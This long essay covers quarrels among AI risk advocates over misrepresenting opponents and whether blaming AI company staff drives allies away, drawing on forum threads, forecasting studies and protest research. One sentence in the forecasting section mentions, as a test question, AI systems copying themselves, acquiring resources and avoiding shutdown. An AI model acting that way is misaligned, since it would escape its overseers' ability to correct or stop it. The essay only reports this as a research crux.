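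1. AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but good scientists don't speculate about new dangers. They worry only about risks that the data already show, which also makes them look credible and gains them influence.
2. Anyone who doubts that alignment will work has to prove it, and until then everybody should act as if things are under control. But anyone who thinks governments could agree to limit AI has to prove that too, so there is no harm in making an agreement harder.
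3. Worried people should play down their worries together, so that they don't look like alarmists and will have power later if they need it.

Alexander replied on X that this wasn't true, and that Bensinger should say whom he meant and what they had said. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, as putting his p(doom) at 50%, calling the situation terrifying, and saying that if everyone thought as he did they would probably pause AI development. He also quoted Amodei as giving a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". Alexander then criticised MIRI, saying that it had helped to start the AI race by exciting investors about superintelligence, that its manner drove people away, and that it and a few people in PauseAI were trying to "sabotage every other strategy".

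Shlegeris responded to both men on LessWrong, a forum popular with advocates. He considered Bensinger's points separately for Anthropic's leaders and for the people who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022, including Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra. The table gives his verdicts.

| Bensinger's point | Anthropic's leaders | Open Philanthropy's AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Worry only about risks the data already show | Reasonable, as a simple version of their position | Wrong, because they began analysing superintelligence years ago |
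| Make others prove that alignment will fail or that treaties can work | A somewhat reasonable accusation | Wrong |
| Play down worries together | Not very representative | Wrong, and Shlegeris had never felt any such pressure from them |

He thought Bensinger should be ashamed of the post, and guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to the Open Philanthropy researchers about any of this. But he also thought Alexander had overstated Amodei's fear of an AI takeover and blamed MIRI for too much. He pointed out that most of the people Amodei needs to persuade have never heard of MIRI.

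Shlegeris talks regularly to the researchers he was defending, so he is a good source on what they believe, though not a neutral one. According to him, Bensinger's description was partly right about one group, but Bensinger then applied it to a second group that it didn't fit.

### Correcting and narrowing the claim

Bensinger apologised to Shlegeris for sounding harsher than he intended and for seeming to criticise everyone who had ever worked at Open Philanthropy. He called his phrase about Amodei and the "cluster" needlessly confusing and sloppy, because it conflated the current views of a few leaders with habits he thought were widespread in EA. He added that it "didn't help that I was sarcastically embedding my criticisms into my summaries". He still thought his broader criticism of EA's culture was substantially correct.

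Alexander accepted most of what Shlegeris said about him. He had noticed several members of MIRI's communications staff attacking effective altruists and had assumed this was MIRI's policy. When Yudkowsky told him it wasn't, Alexander withdrew the claim and apologised. He agreed that he should aim his complaint at a smaller group, roughly PauseAI, Bensinger and "maybe sort of Eliezer", but he couldn't find a word for them that didn't also cover people he liked. Bensinger had run into much the same problem with the label "Open-Phil-ish".

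These were good corrections because each man said which claim was wrong and why he had made it. The claims that remained were also easier to check than claims about what a cluster of people believes. Bensinger's narrower complaint is that Anthropic gives the public a calmer picture than its leaders' beliefs justify. He cites public testimony in which Amodei told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", although Amodei expects very powerful AI within a few years.

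Bensinger had been in a similar position seven months earlier. In September 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, posted a short critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger described him as "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen" and attributed several optimistic beliefs to him: that alignment is easy enough to solve in time with help from weaker AIs, that even the least careful companies will behave responsibly or somebody will stop them, and that governments shouldn't monitor the computing power used for AI.

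MacAskill answered these claims one at a time. He supported monitoring computing power and thought the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 1% and 10%, much lower than MIRI's estimate but not a reason for inaction. He preferred to try everything that might help, including ways to slow AI's progress when it begins to improve itself. He had also written at length about how people might ruin the future even if alignment succeeds, so he was surprised to read that he trusted whoever built superintelligence to use it wisely.

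He also conceded that his sentence about regulating computing power was badly worded, and that there was "a grain of truth" in two of Bensinger's claims. He expects that once AI automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year, whereas some advocates expect ten or more. He also tentatively leaned towards thinking that faster progress now would be mildly good, partly because society would take notice sooner. Bensinger could see from these concessions where the two of them really disagreed, which he could not have learned from a flat denial.

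Bensinger had hedged his post with phrases such as "as far as I can tell" and "if I've understood his view". These didn't help much, because a reader who sees half a dozen alarming beliefs in a row is likely to remember the beliefs and forget the hedges. When Shlegeris told him that the summary had looked like "a ridiculous straw man", Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident. He said he should have presented MacAskill with dilemmas and asked which side he chose, instead of guessing at a whole worldview and criticising his guess. He also linked to the correction at the top of his post, which was useful because few people who read an accusation will later search the comments for a retraction.

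Shlegeris thought such mistakes happen because people at MIRI tend to hear a plan that is guaranteed to work when somebody says that some fact about the world means things will probably be fine. MacAskill expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to learn from each generation of systems. Bensinger took this as a proposal to race ahead and rely on gradual progress for safety, and reasonably objected that it was a terrible proposal.

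### "I was describing what they do"

Before he saw Shlegeris's comment, Bensinger had defended his three points to Alexander differently. He said he had never claimed that Anthropic's and Open Philanthropy's leaders would happily endorse them. He had worded them to bring out the flaws, hoping to wake those people up, because years of milder conversations had changed nothing. He also thought Alexander's quotations missed the point. He argued that what matters is the average statement from Anthropic, with more weight on the ones it tries hardest to publicise, since anyone can find a frightening remark by Amodei. Amodei gave his 25% figure when an interviewer asked for a number, and Anthropic has not put it in a banner on its home page.

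It is sensible to judge a company's candour by what it usually says. If a firm publishes one alarming essay a year and otherwise sounds like any other software business, its customers will mainly notice the ordinary messages. But neither man measured anything, since Alexander had a handful of quotations and Bensinger had an impression of an average. Somebody could settle much of the disagreement by counting how many of Anthropic's posts, interviews and pieces of testimony from one year mention catastrophe, and how many people saw each one.

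The defence is weaker as an account of what Bensinger wrote. He described Anthropic's leaders as thinking that arguments have "a terrible track record in AI", which is a claim about their reasons, not a claim that Anthropic behaves as if arguments were worthless. If all the evidence is about conduct, the description should be too. He could have made the same complaint, without inventing anybody's thoughts, by writing that Anthropic seldom tells the public how dangerous its leaders think AI is.

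Bensinger used a similar defence about MacAskill. He accepted that he had misread MacAskill, but still expected most readers of the review to get the same wrong impression, and thought MacAskill could easily have prevented it. He didn't think they would learn that MacAskill considered the companies reckless or the situation frightening. He could be right, since a writer is partly responsible for what a short post leads people to believe. But this is an accusation about the review's effect on readers, whereas Bensinger had originally described MacAskill's beliefs. Shlegeris disagreed with him about the effect too, and nobody asked readers what they had concluded.

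### "It's true of somebody"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Shlegeris had tested the summary on the wrong people. Bensinger had written about "Dario and a cluster", and hardly any of the researchers on Shlegeris's list still worked at the foundation. Habryka admitted the points were somewhat "strawman-y", but he considered them reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders. They also matched his best guesses about Alexander Berger, head of Coefficient Giving, and Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

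Habryka had a point about Anthropic, and the table shows that Shlegeris partly agreed with him. Shlegeris replied that the people Habryka named hold different beliefs, and that the points didn't describe any of them especially well. For instance, he didn't think Berger expected AI to become vastly superhuman soon. He didn't think Amodei did either, because Amodei doubts that intelligence far above the human level would be much more useful.

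Habryka then said that Karnofsky had sounded like this ten years earlier, and Cotra a few years ago. A commenter who remembered nothing of the kind from Cotra asked ChatGPT to search her writings and concluded that it had found nothing. Habryka noticed that the same output reported "clear resonances" with the points. The closest passage was Cotra's request that people not share a draft too widely, because it was unfinished and didn't represent the foundation's view. Habryka said he could probably find better evidence, but that it would take a long time and might be in private documents or conversations.

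By this stage the claim had weakened from a statement about what influential people believe now to a statement about the impression a single researcher used to give. Someone who defends a description by pointing to another person who fits it should be able to name that person, quote them, and show that the original description was about them. Habryka could do most of this for Amodei but not for Cotra.

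Bensinger explained that he still partly associated MacAskill with an earlier version of MacAskill, who was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes and wanted EA to nudge long-term social trends. MacAskill asked which version that was. He had listed preventing near-term catastrophes as a top priority even in his first book on effective altruism, published in 2015.

Treating people as a group still has some merit. One commenter who defended Bensinger's grouping estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the people in EA who work on AI safety, weighted by talent. People tend to defer to their employer, so the company's attitudes could spread well beyond its leaders. Another commenter replied that coworkers and married couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often disagree completely about AI. A count of jobs can show that Anthropic has influence over EA without showing that any particular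 person shares Amodei's opinions.

### "You do it too"

Alexander thought that anyone attacking Open Philanthropy's careful wording should first acknowledge that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems". Bensinger replied that MIRI had not sped AI up much, if at all, and that he could be right about Anthropic even if MIRI were as guilty as the AI companies. His second point was right, because Alexander's charge is relevant to whether anyone should take MIRI's advice about public relations, but not to whether Karnofsky and Amodei hide their worries.

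Bensinger also made counter-charges. He complained that *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, opens with easily checked falsehoods about MIRI's position and calls people who disagree "quasi-religious". He added that the essay doesn't name MIRI, so readers can't compare the description with what MIRI has written. His objection to criticising unnamed people is reasonable, and it is very close to what Alexander and Shlegeris had said about "Open-Phil-ish".

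When advocates reply that critics have misrepresented them, the reply is useful if it also corrects the error. Bensinger's reply to MacAskill said that critics often misstate the book's thesis as a claim that present-day alignment research is irrelevant to superintelligence, when MIRI's view is that such research is insufficient. MacAskill then asked how, if the research is merely insufficient, MIRI can be so sure that nothing short of a worldwide halt would make a meaningful difference. This question is harder for MIRI than the original objection, and reaching it helped both sides. Reviewers do sometimes get the book wrong. Robinson criticised it on X for "presenting doom as a foregone conclusion", even though its title begins with "If" and its authors want governments to prevent the disaster.

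Habryka's counter-charge against Alexander shows that an accusation of caricature can itself rest on a misreading. Alexander had written that if MIRI had got its way, the world would have gained "a couple more years" and wasted them. Habryka took this to mean a short pause. Because MIRI wants the means for a long halt, he accused Alexander of knowingly misrepresenting it: "I feel like we both know this is a strawman." Another commenter suggested that Alexander meant the delay that would have followed if safety-minded people had refused to help build AI. Habryka agreed that he had misunderstood, though he disliked the correct interpretation just as much.

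The blogger Zack Davis thought a puzzle from game theory explained why everyone in the thread felt wronged. Two players each ask for a percentage of a pie. If the requests add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. An even split is stable, because a player who asks for more leaves both with nothing and one who asks for less gets less. But any other pair that adds up to 100, such as 35 and 65, is stable for the same reasons. The rules don't determine which split is fair. Davis added that in real disputes people can't agree on how to measure the slices, so each side sees itself as generous and the other as greedy.

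If that's right, arguing won't settle who started it. One participant reported constant attacks from people like Bensinger but had never experienced what Bensinger was complaining about, and suspected Bensinger could say the reverse. The same person thought both original posts were about equally wrong, and that each would have been popular with its own side if nobody had criticised it.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, handled another critical reviewer quite differently. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, had argued that the book was far too confident. Harms wrote a long response disagreeing, but began by calling him "smart, substantive, and clearly engaging in good faith" and encouraging people to read his review. Harms also wrote near the top that Adelstein "gets the most important part right". He therefore told readers that the two agreed on something before explaining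 their disagreements, whereas Bensinger thought MacAskill's review had failed to mention such agreement.

### Must a fair summary pass the ideological Turing test?

In the argument about Cotra, Habryka said that Bensinger's points were never the kind of summary that passes an ideological Turing test, and that summaries of other people's views often shouldn't pass one. He thought writers should ideally warn readers when a summary is not of that kind, and that a better version of Bensinger's post would have done so.

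He is right that the test can't be a rule for every description of an opponent. Bensinger also accuses Anthropic of misleading the public about whether its safety policy was a binding commitment. Anthropic would never accept that description, and critics couldn't make the accusation if they needed its agreement. People also deceive themselves, hold contradictory beliefs, and sometimes say things they don't mean. Shlegeris considered whether the Open Philanthropy researchers might privately hold the views in Bensinger's summary while denying them in public. He said people would then have to judge from confusing private evidence and public actions, which he didn't think would favour Bensinger.

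The exception doesn't cover statements about what somebody thinks. People are usually the best authority on their own opinions, so a writer who contradicts them needs evidence and should say that he is contradicting them. A critic can nearly always state a view in words its holder would accept, and then argue that it has bad consequences or that the holder's behaviour doesn't match it. Bensinger did both at once, so readers couldn't tell his report of the view from his criticism of it.

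Habryka asked ChatGPT to rewrite two of Bensinger's points in neutral language that someone might endorse. The first point became a preference for keeping risk assessment "tightly tied to currently observable systems and evidence", and the third became advice to be selective and disciplined about presenting concerns. Many sensible people would agree with both statements. Bensinger could have quoted them and explained why he thought they were disastrous when superintelligence might be a few years away. But his readers would then have had to think about whether he was right, because the neutral versions don't sound foolish.

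Bensinger, whom Habryka was defending, had previously taken the stricter view. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Bensinger argued that people should normally try to understand what the other person believes. He thought "steelmanning", which means answering the best form of an opponent's argument even if the opponent didn't give it, was useful only occasionally. Davis replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that anyone who mainly wants the truth should improve an opponent's arguments wherever possible, and seldom needs to be able to imitate the opponent.

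Several commenters on Davis's post thought that steelmanning was better for assessing positions and the ideological Turing test for understanding people, which is a sensible compromise. Someone who wants to know whether AI will be dangerous can look for the best argument on each side, whoever holds it, but anyone trying to persuade or co-operate with particular people has to know what they think. One commenter added that a strengthened argument can mislead, because readers may assume that somebody believes it.

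By this standard, Bensinger needed to pass the test, because he said he wanted to wake up people in and around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and a description gives people no reason to change their behaviour if they don't recognise themselves in it. Davis's approach would have been fine if Bensinger had only wanted to know whether scientists should speculate about dangers they can't yet observe.

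Shlegeris recommended that Bensinger check future summaries with AI models, which takes little effort. He had given models only Bensinger's review and asked whether its account of MacAskill was fair, and they rated it inaccurate. MacAskill had similarly used GPT-5 Pro to summarise MIRI's book so that his own biases wouldn't affect the result. A model can compare a summary with a short text fairly well, and it has no personal ties to either side. The method didn't work in the Cotra search, where the question was whether years of writing had given a certain impression, and both sides could find support for their view in the model's answer.

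### Debates, shared forecasts and joint statements

Recording a debate is the simplest way to stop people from misquoting each other, and it also lets an opponent object on the spot. But when the audience votes on the winner, a speaker can gain support by making the other side look silly. Pinker gave much the same reason for refusing to debate Alexander. The most famous public debate on this subject, the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, was decided by such a vote. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun and Mitchell won because the share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from about 67% to 64%.

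Written debates leave more room for correction. In late 2021 MIRI published online conversations between Yudkowsky and several researchers who disagreed with him, including Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Ngo summarised the discussion as it went along, and MIRI published his summaries with comments from the other side. Readers could see where Ngo had misunderstood Yudkowsky and how Yudkowsky would have put it. But the conversations ran to tens of thousands of words, which few people outside the field will read.

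*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The follow-up tested whether worried forecasters and sceptics disagreed because they misunderstood each other. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The organisers concluded that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, because people in each group could summarise the other's arguments.

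To find good cruxes, the organisers asked participants how likely various events were before 2030, and how likely catastrophe would be if each event did or didn't happen. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the organisers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about things nobody will observe by 2030, such as how people would respond to more powerful systems.

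The study corrected the caricature that the sceptics considered AI harmless. Their figures for 2100 alone might have given that impression, because many of them expected serious trouble but much later or in a different form. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and counted very low well-being and a large fall in population as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would do severe harm was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. With only 22 participants, the medians could easily have been different in another group.

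A joint statement goes further than one side's claim to have summarised the other fairly, because both sides have to sign it. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would spread through society over decades, as electricity did. It came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, and readers treated the two as opposites. In November 2025 the two teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that could match people in every area. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

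Those two sentences contradict the most common misdescription of each team. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI would stop being ordinary if it became capable enough, and the *AI 2027* team doesn't think today's chatbots are about to take over. The teams also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that companies should be more open about their work, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI-driven AI research. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might arrive and how quickly it would change the world.

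The statement wasn't meant to resolve that disagreement and didn't, but it gave later critics a short text to check before describing either team. Bensinger had no such text for his "cluster". The method requires opponents who are willing to work together. Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* authors were already on good enough terms to write something jointly, but the people most likely to caricature each other usually aren't.

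## Does moral blame drive potential allies away?

AI risk advocates disagree about how to talk to the people who build AI. Some tell engineers that their work is wrong and that they should quit. Others think this insults people whose help the movement needs, many of whom share its fears. The argument became heated in autumn 2026, but advocates had a similar one in June 2025, when people from the AI companies joined in and described how the blame sounded to them.

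### Courage and the word "evil"

Nate Soares started the 2025 argument with *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025), which urges people who fear extinction to say so loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. Soares thinks listeners will find this belief embarrassing if advocates seem embarrassed by it, and are more likely to treat the danger as obvious and serious if advocates do. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start within three years.

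Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that his evidence is selective, since most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Nobody showed the same readers a milder book for comparison. But the endorsements show that a blunt warning needn't put off people outside the field, some of whom began as sceptics. One commenter agreed that it helps not to seem ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't.

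Soares was advising people on what to say, not whom to condemn, and he acknowledges in a footnote that apparent arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash. But he also criticises many of his own allies on moral grounds, calling them "far too cowardly".

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied on LessWrong that advocates also needed the courage to stigmatise the people who lead, fund, defend and work in the AI industry, and to denounce them as "traitors to our species". He argued that people judge other people rather than abstract forces, and that any parent denounces someone who threatens their children. If advocates say that AI companies may kill everybody but stay friendly with their staff, he argued, they will look as if they don't believe it. Miller thought that many advocates went easy on AI researchers because they were friends, housemates or the same sort of person.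 He added that after a few months of shame and ostracism, former staff could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers.

Drake Thomas, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, answered that "evil" misdescribes nearly all of these people. He said most range from unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good to principled people trying hard to improve the world. He thought anyone who met them after hearing Miller's description would find the description obviously disingenuous. Thomas believes his own work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but puts the chance that it is a horrible mistake at about 25%.

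He thought it fair to blame people for particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or saying something cowardly to win favour, and even to accuse staff at the major labs of something like negligence or wilful ignorance. But he didn't think someone's job title showed bad character.

Miller called this special pleading by an insider. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, he wrote, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and AI researchers can't claim ignorance when their own chief executives acknowledge the danger. Thomas replied that such a calculation reveals little about the character of people who don't share Miller's beliefs about AI. He thought most people in the same position would fail to examine the arguments properly. Another commenter gave the good answer that most people never take a job with so much power over others, and that those who seek one take on a duty to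 use it well.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which advocates would tell engineers that their work is evil without calling the engineers themselves evil. The commenter cited a story in the Talmud in which Berurya corrects her husband, Rabbi Meir, for praying that some local hooligans should die. She tells him to pray for an end to sins, not sinners. The commenter argued that calling people evil closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change gradually. Miller accepted that his approach would polarise people and considered this a reason to adopt it soon. He thought that a decade of polite conversation had failed and that advocates should force people to take sides while they still had some leverage.

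The discussion soon turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. An alignment researcher at OpenAI objected. They took the risk seriously, followed the forum and had pre-ordered Soares's book, so they were about as close to an ally as an AI company is likely to contain. They had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent and did not look forward to dealing with people who made it. Most people in the thread hadn't made it, and one angry reader can't show how often blame repels people. But if the purpose was to get AI company staff to reconsider, the conversation went badly.

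### Against SURA

By autumn 2026 advocates were arguing less about what to call AI company staff and more about what to ask of them. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* attacks the view that companies, employees and countries should all "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As he describes it, employees should quit even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its rivals, and a country should restrict AI whether or not others do.

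Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, a worldwide pause, and Plan C, everything else. He would prefer Plan A but doesn't expect it. In the version of Plan C he hopes for, the companies most concerned about alignment stay ahead of the others, stop just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. He therefore worries that moral pressure on these companies could drive out their most careful people and leave colleagues with fewer scruples in charge.

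Someone made a similar point in reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal for AI staff to quit. The respondent put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, but thought that whoever replaced a worried researcher would probably be almost as able and care far less. The respondent therefore thought it better for the researcher to stay until a large group could press their bosses for a pause. The appeal itself told staff that they were "not going to get the light cone of the universe" (everything within reach), as if that were their goal, but a researcher who had hoped to prevent a disaster would hardly recognise that motive.

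Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Alexander that humanity might have to rely on Plan C, and called this Alexander's strongest point. He accepted that driving every careful person out of the leading companies would hurt, but thought a few more resignations would have a different effect, because someone who leaves and explains why can alert politicians and the public. He expected reasonable pressure to help even Plan C. He also rejected the argument that it is fine to build something dangerous because somebody else would build it anyway.

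The dispute about blame partly depends on how hard alignment is. Alexander told Oliver Habryka that he put his overall p(doom) at 25%, and that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. If those figures are right, driving away the people who would carry out the plan is very harmful. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Someone who agrees with Habryka has much less to lose by offending the company's staff.

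The one-company pause that Irving defends wouldn't require mass resignations, because researchers would move to other work. He adds that persuading a company to pause only if others do isn't simply easier than persuading it to pause unconditionally, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Staff can argue for his proposal at work, whereas those told to quit would have to give up their jobs before anyone knows whether quitting will help.

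Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thought it amounted to the same thing as the cruder demand that America win the AI race, since both rely on the good people getting there first. He contrasted this with Alexander's own earlier essays, which taught him to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. One of them calls logical argument an "asymmetric weapon" because, unlike rhetoric, it works better for people who are right.

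Moral condemnation seems to be a symmetric weapon in this sense, because accelerationists can just as easily say that people who delay AI are letting patients die of diseases AI could cure. Buterin himself criticised the plan severely, but he called Alexander one of his heroes.

### Deserved blame and sincere blame

Advocates often argue about whether AI staff deserve blame when their disagreement is about whether blaming them would do any good. These are different questions, because deserved blame can still make matters worse. A separate concern among advocates is whether their own restraint makes them seem insincere.

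Some arithmetic shows why it is so hard to judge whether an engineer deserves blame. Suppose, to invent a number, that an engineer's career raises the probability of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which a good salary can't justify. An engineer who lowers the probability by the same amount saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can measure such small changes, and Miller and Thomas disagree about whether work like Thomas's raises or lowers the risk. It is easier to judge whether somebody made a serious effort to find out, so Thomas was right to treat negligence as a more reasonable charge than evil. An engineer accused of negligence can also respond by looking into the risk more carefully.

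The case for sincerity is stronger than people who dislike angry rhetoric may think. Wennerberg finds it odd that researchers who expect an apocalypse make charts about it, but doubts that anyone would accuse the members of Stop AI of not meaning what they say. *a frontier ai company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to companies, arguing that if a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared killing everyone, governments would find it hard to dismiss the fear as marketing.

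But calm people can be sincere too. An oncologist who discusses a patient's chances in a level voice isn't pretending that cancer is harmless. And an advocate who puts on anger because it persuades people is less sincere than one who shows them a chart. Miller certainly seems to mean what he says, but he also recommends blame as a tactic, and even specifies how long the offenders should despair before anyone forgives them.

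### Experiments on reproach and protest

People can resent a moral choice even when the person making it doesn't criticise anyone. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters to write down words they associated with vegetarians. About 47% gave negative words, and the words tended to be more negative when the participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, Minson and Monin varied the order of the questions. Participants who first imagined how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians less favourably than participants who gave their ratings first.

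For AI, this suggests that a researcher who quits quietly on principle may annoy former colleagues almost as much as one who lectures them. Advocates who soften their language could still meet some resentment. But the study measured dislike of vegetarians, not what participants ate afterwards, and people sometimes take advice from someone they dislike.

*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), an earlier set of experiments by Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez, more closely matches the position of AI engineers. Some participants carried out a task with racist implications and then learned of someone who had refused to do it. They disliked that person, but observers who hadn't done the task did not. In another of the experiments, observers preferred someone who had refused on principle to someone who had gone along. The resentment disappeared when participants had first written about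 a trait or value important to them, apparently because they then felt less need to defend themselves.

If this holds for AI, a resignation in protest could irritate the engineers who stay and impress the public. The finding also suggests that engineers might listen better to someone who first acknowledges their good intentions, although attempts to replicate other self-affirmation findings have had mixed results. A later experiment by Jan Willem Bolderdijk and colleagues (2018) again found irritation with people who had adopted a sustainable product for moral reasons. But when the choice did not threaten participants' view of themselves, the moral motive seemed to inspire them more than a selfish one.

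Protest raises a different problem because its audience is mostly bystanders. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments, three of them preregistered, in which people read about protests by movements such as animal rights and anti-abortion campaigners. When protesters did something harmful or very disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, readers supported the movement less, largely regardless of their own politics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less. Readers considered the behaviour immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

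The experiments compared tactics and did not test accusations, so their results are more of a warning for Stop AI, whose members chain themselves to gates, than for someone who writes that AI engineers are doing wrong. They also measured opinion shortly after people read a description, so they can't show whether a protest that annoys people also keeps the subject in the news for a month.

An unpopular group may also help its more moderate allies, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. The first was about animal rights, and the second, which was preregistered, was about climate change. Reading about a group with radical tactics made participants more supportive of a moderate group in the same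 movement, because the moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison. A group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

The two findings are compatible, because a radical group can lose support while a more moderate one gains it. MIRI has a radical aim, a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but pursues it through books, interviews and meetings. These findings suggest that its demands are unlikely to make other advocates look moderate. Stop AI might make PauseAI look moderate, but only if people can tell the two groups apart, which is harder when the press calls everyone a doomer.

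Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose only from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparable group of people who missed the news, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

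None of these studies concerned AI. They involved causes that most people already knew about, with familiar villains and decades of argument. Many people are still forming a first impression of AI risk, so a bad impression might do more damage than it did to those causes.

Advocates may also misjudge how well blame is working if they go by how widely their posts are shared. William Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 Twitter messages on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The messages spread mainly among people with the same politics. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) did not find the effect consistently in other datasets, and showed that a deliberately absurd model based on the letters X, Y and Z could produce similar results. Even if Brady's result is right,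 a widely shared post calling engineers evil may have reached very few engineers.

### Machine learning researchers and company staff

Advocates could put off machine learning researchers without blaming them for anything. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, and rated essays by Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley highest. They gave the lowest ratings to long, more speculative texts by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, although neither writer scolds the reader.

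Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and respondents may have wanted to please the interviewer. Even so, this is a respectable result for a single polite conversation. Both studies are dated, since most of this work came before ChatGPT, when a researcher could reasonably regard the subject as science fiction.

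Advocates have also named other things that drive people away. Transformer cites a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts listed the movement's mistakes, mainly that it was too insular and relied too much on theoretical argument. The METR researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation in AI safety to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, and suggested that outsiders might think something was going wrong.

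People inside the companies disagree about how much pressure their managers will tolerate. Soares wanted alignment researchers to mention in interviews, almost in passing, that the race was insane and that everyone, including their own employers, should stop. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this would achieve much, since Hinton had already said it. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees were willing to join in. He also feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them on decisions the researchers could otherwise influence.

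Soares thought that even 12 respected people in one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who used to share Nanda's view now sided with Soares. The researcher remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete worth fearing.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that outside pressure works because companies worry that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He illustrates the kind of criticism he wants with a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. The bill would have let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only by going to a single court in Washington, and the order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have stopped states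 from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

Wiblin is angry about this, and calls for "fierce public and expert outrage" when companies misbehave. But he criticises a particular action, so an Anthropic employee could read the draft, decide that he was right and complain to a manager. Staff who have been told that they are traitors to the species have less reason to complain, because only resignation would improve their standing. Wiblin's method also depends on many employees wanting to do the right thing, which he says they do.

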